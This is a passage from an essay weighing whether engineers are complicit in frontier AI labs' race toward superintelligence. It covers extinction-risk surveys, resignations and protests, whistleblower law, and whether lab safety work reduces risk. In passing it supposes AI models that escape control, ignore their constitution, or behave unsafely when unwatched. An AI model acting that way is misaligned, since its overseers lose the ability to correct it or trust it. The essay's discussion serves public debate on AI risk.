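Coxon was therefore objecting to the race itself and to Anthropic's part in it, not reporting a specific breach of the rules. Critics pointed out that he had not been at Anthropic long and had not worked on alignment. This matters less because colleagues who did work on alignment quickly confirmed the main facts, so his case does not depend on things only he witnessed.

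Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to do so.

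Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees are generally the most worried. He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Unlike Hubinger, he gave his reason for staying at Anthropic: he hopes his safety research there will reduce the chance of extinction.

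The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* suggests that Coxon and Hubinger both weighed the argument that stopping would hand the frontier to whoever worries least, and that only Hubinger found it a good enough reason to stay. That may be true, but Hubinger doesn't endorse the argument in his post. Coxon also did capability work, while Hubinger and Marks do safety work. Someone could consistently believe that frontier development is reckless, that nobody should help train the models, and that somebody should try to make them safer while training goes on. So Hubinger and Marks's decision to stay is not evidence that they think frontier development is permissible.

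Their posts do show that they know about the danger, and make it harder for anyone else at Anthropic to claim ignorance. Amodei can't claim ignorance either. According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

### What researchers say about the odds

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. When the group asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI systems causing such an outcome, the median was 10 percent.

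Nolan notes that the second figure is close to Hubinger's. But the question behind that figure set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, so his estimate is considerably gloomier.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger survey that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Among its 2,778 respondents, the medians for the same two questions were again 5 and 10 percent. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 15 percent of the people invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. They also answered long before the break-ins of 2026, so their answers are not an up-to-date forecast.

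None of these numbers is a measurement. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because they have watched thousands of valves, but there is no comparable record of civilisations building superintelligence. Agreement among insiders may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the huge audience for Coxon's posts does not make them more credible.

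Still, the surveys are enough to refute an engineer who says only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously, though they don't establish that the risk is 10 percent, or even 1 percent.

### Foresight and culpable ignorance

Helpers can meet Lepora and Goodin's condition for blame, that they knew or should have known, without being certain that a disaster will happen. A man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour doesn't know whether the gun will go off, but knowing that it might is enough to meet the condition.

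It is harder to say when someone should have known. The mathematician W. K. Clifford gave a classic example in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that may need expensive repairs. He has doubts, but he reminds himself how many voyages it has survived, dismisses his suspicions about the builders, and comes to sincerely believe the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford says he is guilty of the deaths because he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had.

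Catholic moralists call ignorance vincible if the person could have overcome it with reasonable effort, and they hold that person responsible for it. How much effort is reasonable depends on the person and on the stakes. A data labeller can hardly investigate a lab's training methods, but a training engineer at Anthropic can read what the head of alignment science has written and may be able to ask him about it directly.

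Lab staff with shares have money at stake, as Clifford's shipowner did. At the presentation of the pope's encyclical, Anthropic's Chris Olah acknowledged that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* quotes him asking for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". An engineer whose estimate of the risk fell soon after a job offer has reason to distrust the new estimate.

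Estimates can also be biased upwards. Lambert reports that he and his friends outside the labs think lab staff, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that warps their forecasts. Believing that the fate of the world depends on one's work is flattering, so people at a lab should check their views against those of well-informed people who have neither shares nor a reputation to protect.

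Two conscientious engineers may still disagree about the risk of extinction. One may find Lambert's account of self-improvement convincing and put the risk at 0.1 percent, while the other agrees with Hubinger and puts it at 10 percent. Neither is obviously unreasonable. If the first engineer turns out to be wrong, most people would blame them much less than someone who never thought about the risk, and perhaps not at all.

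But the first engineer also knows that many competent people disagree, and should adjust the estimate to reflect that. Suppose the engineer gives nine-tenths of the weight to a risk of 0.1 percent and one-tenth to a risk of 10 percent. The average is 0.09 plus 1, or 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the original figure. Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny has to be extremely confident for the estimate to stay tiny once it includes the chance of being wrong.

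### If the catastrophe never happens

If the labs keep racing and everything turns out well, their engineers may seem blameless, because complicity requires a principal wrong and nobody was hurt.

Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases in which blame seems to depend on chance. In a well-known example from Thomas Nagel, a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked runs over a child, while another driver who was just as careless gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver more. Clifford thought the shipowner would still have been guilty if the ship had arrived, even though no one would have found him out.

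The philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour, using a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet, and the chamber is empty. A sceptic can say that the neighbour has lost nothing that matters to him, since he comes to no harm and never learns of the danger. Yet hardly anyone would deny that the man wronged him, and a friend who lent the revolver for that purpose would be complicit in the wrong.

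A worker can therefore be complicit in a risk that never materialises, as long as taking the risk was itself wrong. Luck may still affect what the worker owes afterwards. A careless driver who kills a child owes the parents something that an equally careless driver who hits nobody does not. But it makes no sense to wait for the outcome before assigning blame for risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to assign it if extinction happened, and if blame depended on results, nobody would be blameworthy if it didn't.

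### Two engineers, at 0.1 percent and 10 percent

Suppose the two engineers who honestly disagree work on training efficiency at the same lab. Each has estimated the chance that frontier development at its present pace will kill everyone.

Under the Catholic doctrine, the engineer at 10 percent is hard to excuse, because they are speeding up a project they believe is reckless and are under no duress. The engineer at 0.1 percent may honestly think that the cures outweigh the danger. If that judgement is right, there is no wrong to cooperate in. If it is mistaken, the engineer's sincerity reduces the blame but doesn't change the kind of cooperation.

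Kutz would find less difference between the two engineers. If the project is reckless, both are accountable for taking part in it, whatever they privately believe about the odds. Their estimates matter more in Lepora and Goodin's formula, where the engineer who puts the odds at 10 percent scores high on knowledge of the wrong. The other might score close to zero, but only if they reached their low estimate by looking into the matter.

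A consequentialist will start by comparing expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent risk means 800 million. Suppose that slowing down for a year would cause 10 million deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented. On the first engineer's estimate, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it eliminated the risk. On the second engineer's estimate, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk from 10 percent to below 9.875 percent. Someone who also counts the future generations who would never exist after extinction will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. These calculations are about how fast the whole project should go, so the engineer at 10 percent may still decide to stay if the argument about a less careful rival succeeds.

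Role morality is strict with an engineer even when the risk of killing everyone is 0.1 percent. Spread over ten years, that risk is about one in 10,000 a year, roughly the most that American regulators want for damage to a nuclear reactor's core, which may kill nobody. Professional engineers also normally expect the builder to show that a system is safe, and a hunch that it probably is would not satisfy them. At 10 percent, the duty to put the public first clearly overrides the employer's schedule. Luban's excuse fails at its first step, because a lab with that chance of killing everyone can hardly count as a good institution unless its absence would leave the world in even greater danger.

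### What would settle the question

Some of the disagreement is about facts that people will learn. If recursive self-improvement runs into the bottlenecks that Lambert expects, engineers who now put the chance of disaster at 10 percent should lower their estimates. If labs cannot follow what their models are doing to the next generation, engineers who say 0.1 percent should raise theirs. If outsiders confirmed that an alignment method worked on models deliberately trained to resist it, that would do more to vindicate the labs than another year without a disaster, which both groups already expect in most cases.

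An enforceable agreement to slow down would test the argument that a lab should keep racing because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. Labs that signed it and let inspectors in would show that fear of their rivals had been a real reason for racing. A lab that refused, even though its main competitors were willing to sign, would have to justify the risk without appealing to what its rivals might do.

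Facts alone don't settle how much danger some people may impose on others for the sake of benefits to all. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how AI is used. A legislature could give society that say by setting a limit on the risk, as regulators do for reactors, but the limit would have little effect until someone could determine whether a given lab was below it.

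## What staff change by staying, leaving or protesting

An engineer who decides that frontier development is reckless can resign, protest or keep working. Which does the most good depends on how the lab and its competitors respond. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases in which several things happened at once, so a change that followed a protest may have had another cause.

### How replaceable lab staff are

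Companies behave as though a few senior researchers are very hard to replace. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million, and The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years. A company may pay this much partly to keep someone away from a rival, but it would be unlikely to do so if the next-best candidate were nearly as good.

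Junior posts are probably much easier to fill. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. They studied ordinary payrolls rather than those of frontier labs, but the labs can recruit the same young developers.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, puts the share at 80 percent for Anthropic. Figures that Google DeepMind released in October 2026, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, show that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

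On these figures, AI could make about 12 percent of the changes alone, and those were probably the easier ones. If an engineer who mostly made such changes resigned, software the lab already runs could take over the same day. But an engineer who directs a dozen AI agents may be harder to do without than one who used to write code alone, because the lab would lose the person directing all twelve.

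Losing that engineer slows the lab only if it is short of engineers. A lab that is short of chips may lose several people and still keep all its chips in use. The training engineer is an exception, because their job is to get more out of the same chips.

Labs don't always fill the posts people leave. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control very powerful AI. Lawfare reports that OpenAI disbanded the team almost immediately after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. So a lab might replace a training engineer within a month but let a safety post lapse. However, Leike said his team had already been struggling to get computing power, so the company's fading interest may have caused both the departures and the end of the team.

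A large group of employees is harder to replace than one engineer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Investors were also pressing the board, so the staff weren't solely responsible for his return, but no lab could have replaced nine-tenths of its people. The employees used that power to bring back a chief executive rather than to slow the company's work.

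### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls learning late that year that the Germans had given up on building one. He left in December. He made no demands and agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

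Nothing suggests that Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project delayed the bomb, which the United States tested less than seven months later. Scientists who protested without leaving had no more effect. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition apparently never reached him.

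Rotblat had more influence later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Many people credit the conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Resigning may have made him more credible, but Szilard, who had stayed, attended the first conference too, so Rotblat could probably have done much of this work without resigning.

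Rotblat's case is more useful as a lesson about reasons for staying. He had joined to deter Hitler, and once that reason lapsed he had no justification left. Few of his colleagues reconsidered, and the reason they most often gave him was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before discussing how anyone should use the bomb. An engineer who joined a lab to keep a less careful rival from getting ahead should check now and then whether that rival is still a threat.

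### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, more than 3,000 employees said that Google "should not be in the business of war". They demanded that he cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

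That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it said it would not develop weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. The staff almost certainly caused this. According to Gizmodo, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

The protesters did not stop Maven, though. Palantir took over much of the work and in 2024 won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which American forces later used in the Iran war. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons. So the protest changed who built the system, and may have delayed it. Engineers who wanted no part in targeting could count that as a success. But for the people in range of the missiles, the effect depends on whether Google's version would have made more or fewer mistakes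 than Palantir's, and nobody knows that.

Companies have also become harder for workers to influence. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reports that companies now retaliate against activists more often and sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from withdrawing under worker pressure.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees have protested about how a customer uses the company's cloud service, Azure. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, demanded that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military. In 2025 one engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted the chief executive's keynote speech, and others held a sit-in inside the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the protesters.

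On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Seven weeks later, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company's other work for the military continued.

Smith attributed the decision to a review that Microsoft had opened because of The Guardian's report. The activists had campaigned for more than a year without getting this result, so the report probably prompted the decision, although the protests may have made the report harder to ignore. The Guardian relied partly on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft, so the people who talked to reporters may have influenced the decision more than those who held the sit-in.

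The effect on Palestinians is less clear, because a supplier, like an engineer, may be replaceable. The Guardian's sources said the unit had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

### The two letters of 2026

In early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse the same demands. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports almost a thousand signers and quotes their view that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was meant to give staff the kind of mutual assurance that Michael Davis hoped a professional code would give engineers.

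OpenAI still announced a partnership with the Defense Department. The company said its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is close to what the signers wanted, though they may not have been the reason for it. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) reported that she wrote that using AI to watch people without a court's permission, or to kill without a person's approval, raised questions that "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied with a correction about her job, saying she had been responsible for hardware and operations and someone else led the robotics division.

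The second letter, published on 28 July, was much less of a protest. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several labs warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any lab to slow down yet, nor did they promise to stop working themselves.

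On the first day there were 1,134 signers (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The latest figure, reported in September, was nearly 1,400 (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the early signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

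The signers include many people who run the labs, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. The signers wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, called the wording too soft. He argued that nobody would be allowed to drive across a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

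Politicians and executives responded quickly. The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios. A week later Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the letter and called for mandatory rules. By September both Altman and Amodei favoured some form of pacing. Yet OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and a week after that American regulation still seemed far off to Gold and colleagues.

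It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development because of the break-in. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), the congressman mentions the break-ins before the letter. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also begins with the break-ins. Anthropic had called for tools to pace AI development a month before the letter, so its staff did not have to persuade it. The letter probably did make it easier for people at competing labs to say the same thing in public.

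### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the company's main safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. On 3 October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge.

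He wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted researchers to find ways to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before labs build much stronger ones. He thought the pressure to do this would have to come from outside, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

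OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. These measures may be sensible, but a company would do much the same after the Hugging Face break-in anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, mentions that OpenAI had also shelved a new version of Astra that week. The reported reason is that the model had failed the company's own safety tests, so Robinson probably doesn't deserve the credit.

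Robinson's essay may still have informed people who can act on it. Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier, could describe the race in general terms, but Robinson had seen how one lab prepared a dozen launches. A well-placed person who resigns in public passes on what they know, while one who leaves quietly only deprives the lab of a critic.

### What activists think works

Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by staff at Google and Microsoft, and found 153 actions described in 154 relevant articles, out of 11,859 returned by the search. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16 percent. Workers acted most often over pay and conditions (28 percent), while Palestine and military work together accounted for 14 percent. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, though the later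 decline may only reflect newspapers covering them less.

Abdalla also compiled a catalogue of 37 kinds of action, with help from eight current and former employees of big technology companies, and asked activists from Google and Microsoft to compare them. The activists saw the actions in sets of four and picked the most and least effective in each. An action's score is the share of times they picked it as most effective minus the share of times they picked it as least effective. They rated risk to the worker the same way. Only five people completed all 74 sets.

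| Family of actions | Perceived risk to the worker | Perceived effect |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and sabotage | Highest | Highest |
| Quitting | Second highest | Below average |
| Protests and strikes | Third highest | Moderate, higher when the matter is urgent |
| Leaks, publicity and teaching | Middling | Among the highest |
| Lawsuits, lobbying and complaints | Middling | Among the lowest |
| Organising and building alliances | Low, except for unionising | Second highest |
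| Deliberately slow or poor work | Low | Lowest |
| Building alternatives and making amends | Lowest | Moderate |

The raters thought resigning in protest was much more effective than resigning quietly and only slightly riskier. They also rated strikes above petitions. Abdalla points out that a company can easily replace two protesting workers but not 2,000.

These ratings are the opinions of a handful of people who were already activists, and Abdalla chose none of them for their experience of frontier labs. The ratings were consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between random halves of the answers, but that doesn't show they are accurate. The high rating for violence also doesn't bear on whether it is permissible. Under the Catholic doctrine, an attack on a colleague is wrong in itself, so its effects can't justify it.

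The raters also considered building a competing product both effective and fairly safe. But this could backfire at a frontier lab. People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and if racing makes every lab less careful, founding another one may have added to the danger they were worried about.

### What it costs to speak

Lab staff often receive much of their pay in shares, which gives their employer leverage over them. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Kelsey Piper revealed this in *Vox*, Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

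A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" except to the companies themselves, The Hill reported. Six of them stayed anonymous. According to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also stayed anonymous, even though their own chief executives supported it. Some may only have wanted to avoid attention online.

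Immigration status can make dismissal much more serious. A worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Under the Catholic doctrine, that worker has a much stronger reason to stay in the job than a citizen with savings and other job offers.

People can also lose their jobs while raising concerns through what they believe are proper channels. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires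 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the firings had to do with speaking out. The three fear that colleagues will now be more reluctant to disagree openly.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law written for whistleblowers at frontier labs. It bars labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large labs must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously within the company.

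The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the safety researcher, but not the training engineer or a data labeller who works for a contractor. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a breach of regulations. It is little help to someone who objects that the lab is racing, because racing is legal.

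The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not a magazine essay or a thread on X. METR is not an authority either, so the Act might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct.

European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go to the press, for instance when the public is in imminent danger. But they too require a suspected breach of the law.

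### Signing a letter and carrying on

Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". A training engineer who feels the same way might sign the statement and continue working to make models train faster.

Under the Catholic doctrine, the signature changes neither how close the work is to the wrong nor whether there is a proportionate reason for it. It is evidence that the engineer does not share the lab's willingness to gamble, and therefore that the cooperation is material, but this evidence is weak because someone who wants to race now could also sign a request for the option to slow down later. Signing also reduces scandal, since colleagues can see that the engineer has doubts, and it partly meets any duty to speak out. The Vatican similarly allowed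 parents to use the disputed vaccines while pressing for alternatives, but those parents had no other way to protect their children, whereas the engineer could get another job.

For Kutz, engineers who sign still take part in the lab's project and remain accountable for it. That accountability may oblige them to object, among other things. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whom Abdalla quotes, reached a similar conclusion about Google's dealings with Israel, although he had not worked on military technology. He wrote that organising "does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely" and that workers should aim to quit, or get fired, as loudly as possible.

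Lepora and Goodin's formula can give an engineer a higher score after they sign. The training engineer in the earlier example scored 0.22, partly because they only half believed that the work was wrong. Suppose they sign after reading more about the danger, which raises their knowledge of the wrong from 0.5 to 0.8. If they no longer want the lab to go ahead, their score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.19, only slightly lower than before. If they still partly want it to go ahead, the formula adds 0.8 × 0.2, and the score rises to about 0.35. The increase comes from their greater knowledge rather than from the signature, though having signed would make it hard for them to claim afterwards that they hadn't known.

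A consequentialist might value the letter much more. Suppose that an international agreement would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation, and that 1,400 signers together raise the chance of an agreement by one percentage point. They save 800,000 lives in expectation, or about 570 each. An engineer whose work adds a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction causes 0.8 deaths in expectation. These figures are invented, but a signature could plausibly matter more than a year of work on training efficiency. That doesn't justify the work, because the engineer could sign and then resign. Staying is justified only if it does some further good, for example because the government listens more to current employees than to former ones.

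Under professional codes, an engineer who knows that the monitoring team needs another week before a training run starts must tell someone who can postpone the run, and may have to refuse to start it. Signing a letter to Washington about the pace of the whole industry does not fulfill that duty. The executives who signed one have even less of an excuse, since they can postpone the run themselves.

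## Whether safety work at a lab reduces harm or assists it

A training engineer who signs a letter calling for a slowdown still works on making models stronger. Many people who share that engineer's fears join a lab to work on safety instead. Safety work is probably the job that conscientious people in the industry choose most often, and they disagree sharply about whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

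### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, largely on the danger that AI might escape human control. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave.

In a long published account of his reasons, he argued that labs can do some useful things more easily than outsiders, such as studying the strongest models and showing the public how they misbehave, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. It seemed to him that the industry would be worse without Anthropic, though he noted that a fair comparison would include what its staff might be doing instead.

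Carlsmith accepts much of the case against his new employer. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it. The only viable defence he sees for a company that tries to build superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway.

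He also accepts objections to the job itself. A better constitution does little about a model that ignores its constitution, and such models may account for most of the danger. Anthropic already employs so many people who worry about AI that they may come to think alike or grow reluctant to criticise the company. Joining would suggest he approved of the company, so he described his disagreements in public. Anthropic agreed that he could keep writing about AI without its approval, except about his work there. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write freely in practice.

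Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't think the decision to work there depends on that. He assumes by default that employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone at a harmful company needs a specific reason to think their own work reduces the harm. This is a sensible test, and a job title with "safety" in it is not enough to pass.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

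The careers charity 80,000 Hours has become warier of frontier labs. The overall verdict of its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) has always been "it's complicated", but the charity substantially revised the details in August 2024, partly because of events at OpenAI such as the end of the Superalignment team.

80,000 Hours originally guessed that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It warned readers off a short list of jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the lab, and that list included making large training runs more efficient, which is the training engineer's job. The revised warning covers the vast majority of jobs at a lab, including design and human resources. The charity also used to present steering a lab's culture as one way for staff to reduce risk, but now says this probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking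 a job.

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and policy even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. Researchers inside a lab have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues, and labs find these jobs hard to fill.

Todd, the charity's co-founder, gave much the same answer in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He finds it frightening to imagine top labs where nobody worries about safety. He thinks a few worried people at a careless lab could at least take the easiest precautions, which may do a lot of good. But he said people who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years. He also advised applicants to question their motives if they conclude that their most useful job is at a famous company that pays extremely well.

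### The case against

Joe Rogero tells engineers that they should never work at a frontier lab. In Rogero's view, labs mainly speed up progress towards machines that nobody can control, and most of their safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems. Labs spend far more on making models powerful than on making them safe, so they will use any safety finding that also improves the product. Contracts may also forbid researchers from sharing important findings outside the company.

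Some people join a lab hoping to raise the alarm when the danger becomes acute. Rogero expects labs to show the most sensitive information only to senior staff, and thinks a whistleblower usually gets just one chance. The evidence may also never convince everyone. Others hope to steer the company, but Rogero thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI already tried that and failed because of the company's incentives.

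Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety staff make a lab look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. Managers can also move safety researchers to product work they had not agreed to do, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.

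Remmelt would also prefer that labs not hire people for safety jobs that are nearly ceremonial. Derek Shiller replied that even those jobs could be worth taking, because engineers would probably take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. Safety staff could also blow the whistle or leave a written record of their warnings. Remmelt answered that the crux was whether they would ever blow the whistle, and asked when they would do it if not now.

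That was in February 2024, and safety staff have since spoken out more than Remmelt feared they would. Some signed that year's letter asking for a right to warn the public, and in September 2026 Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's main claims while still working at Anthropic. But nobody has shown that these warnings stopped a release, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may discourage further warnings.

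A lab can also weaken its critics by hiring them, even without trying to silence them. Employees must keep secrets and get along with colleagues, and they have less time to write. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Sharma's resignation letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter gave no specific reason for leaving, so outsiders learned little about what had gone wrong.

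### How safety work speeds up the industry

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down exactly. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the system practised until that program gave it high scores. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

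OpenAI later used the method on language models, which had often continued a user's text instead of answering it. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. It used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. ChatGPT's success brought money and competitors into the industry, and so probably left less time to prepare for more dangerous systems.

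The researchers had wanted a model that does what people ask, and such a model is also much easier to sell. It is hard to say how much sooner the boom came because they succeeded. Companies had strong reasons to make chatbots follow instructions, and somebody else might have found a way within a year or two. If so, the boom came only that much earlier. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that human feedback arguably sped up the field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

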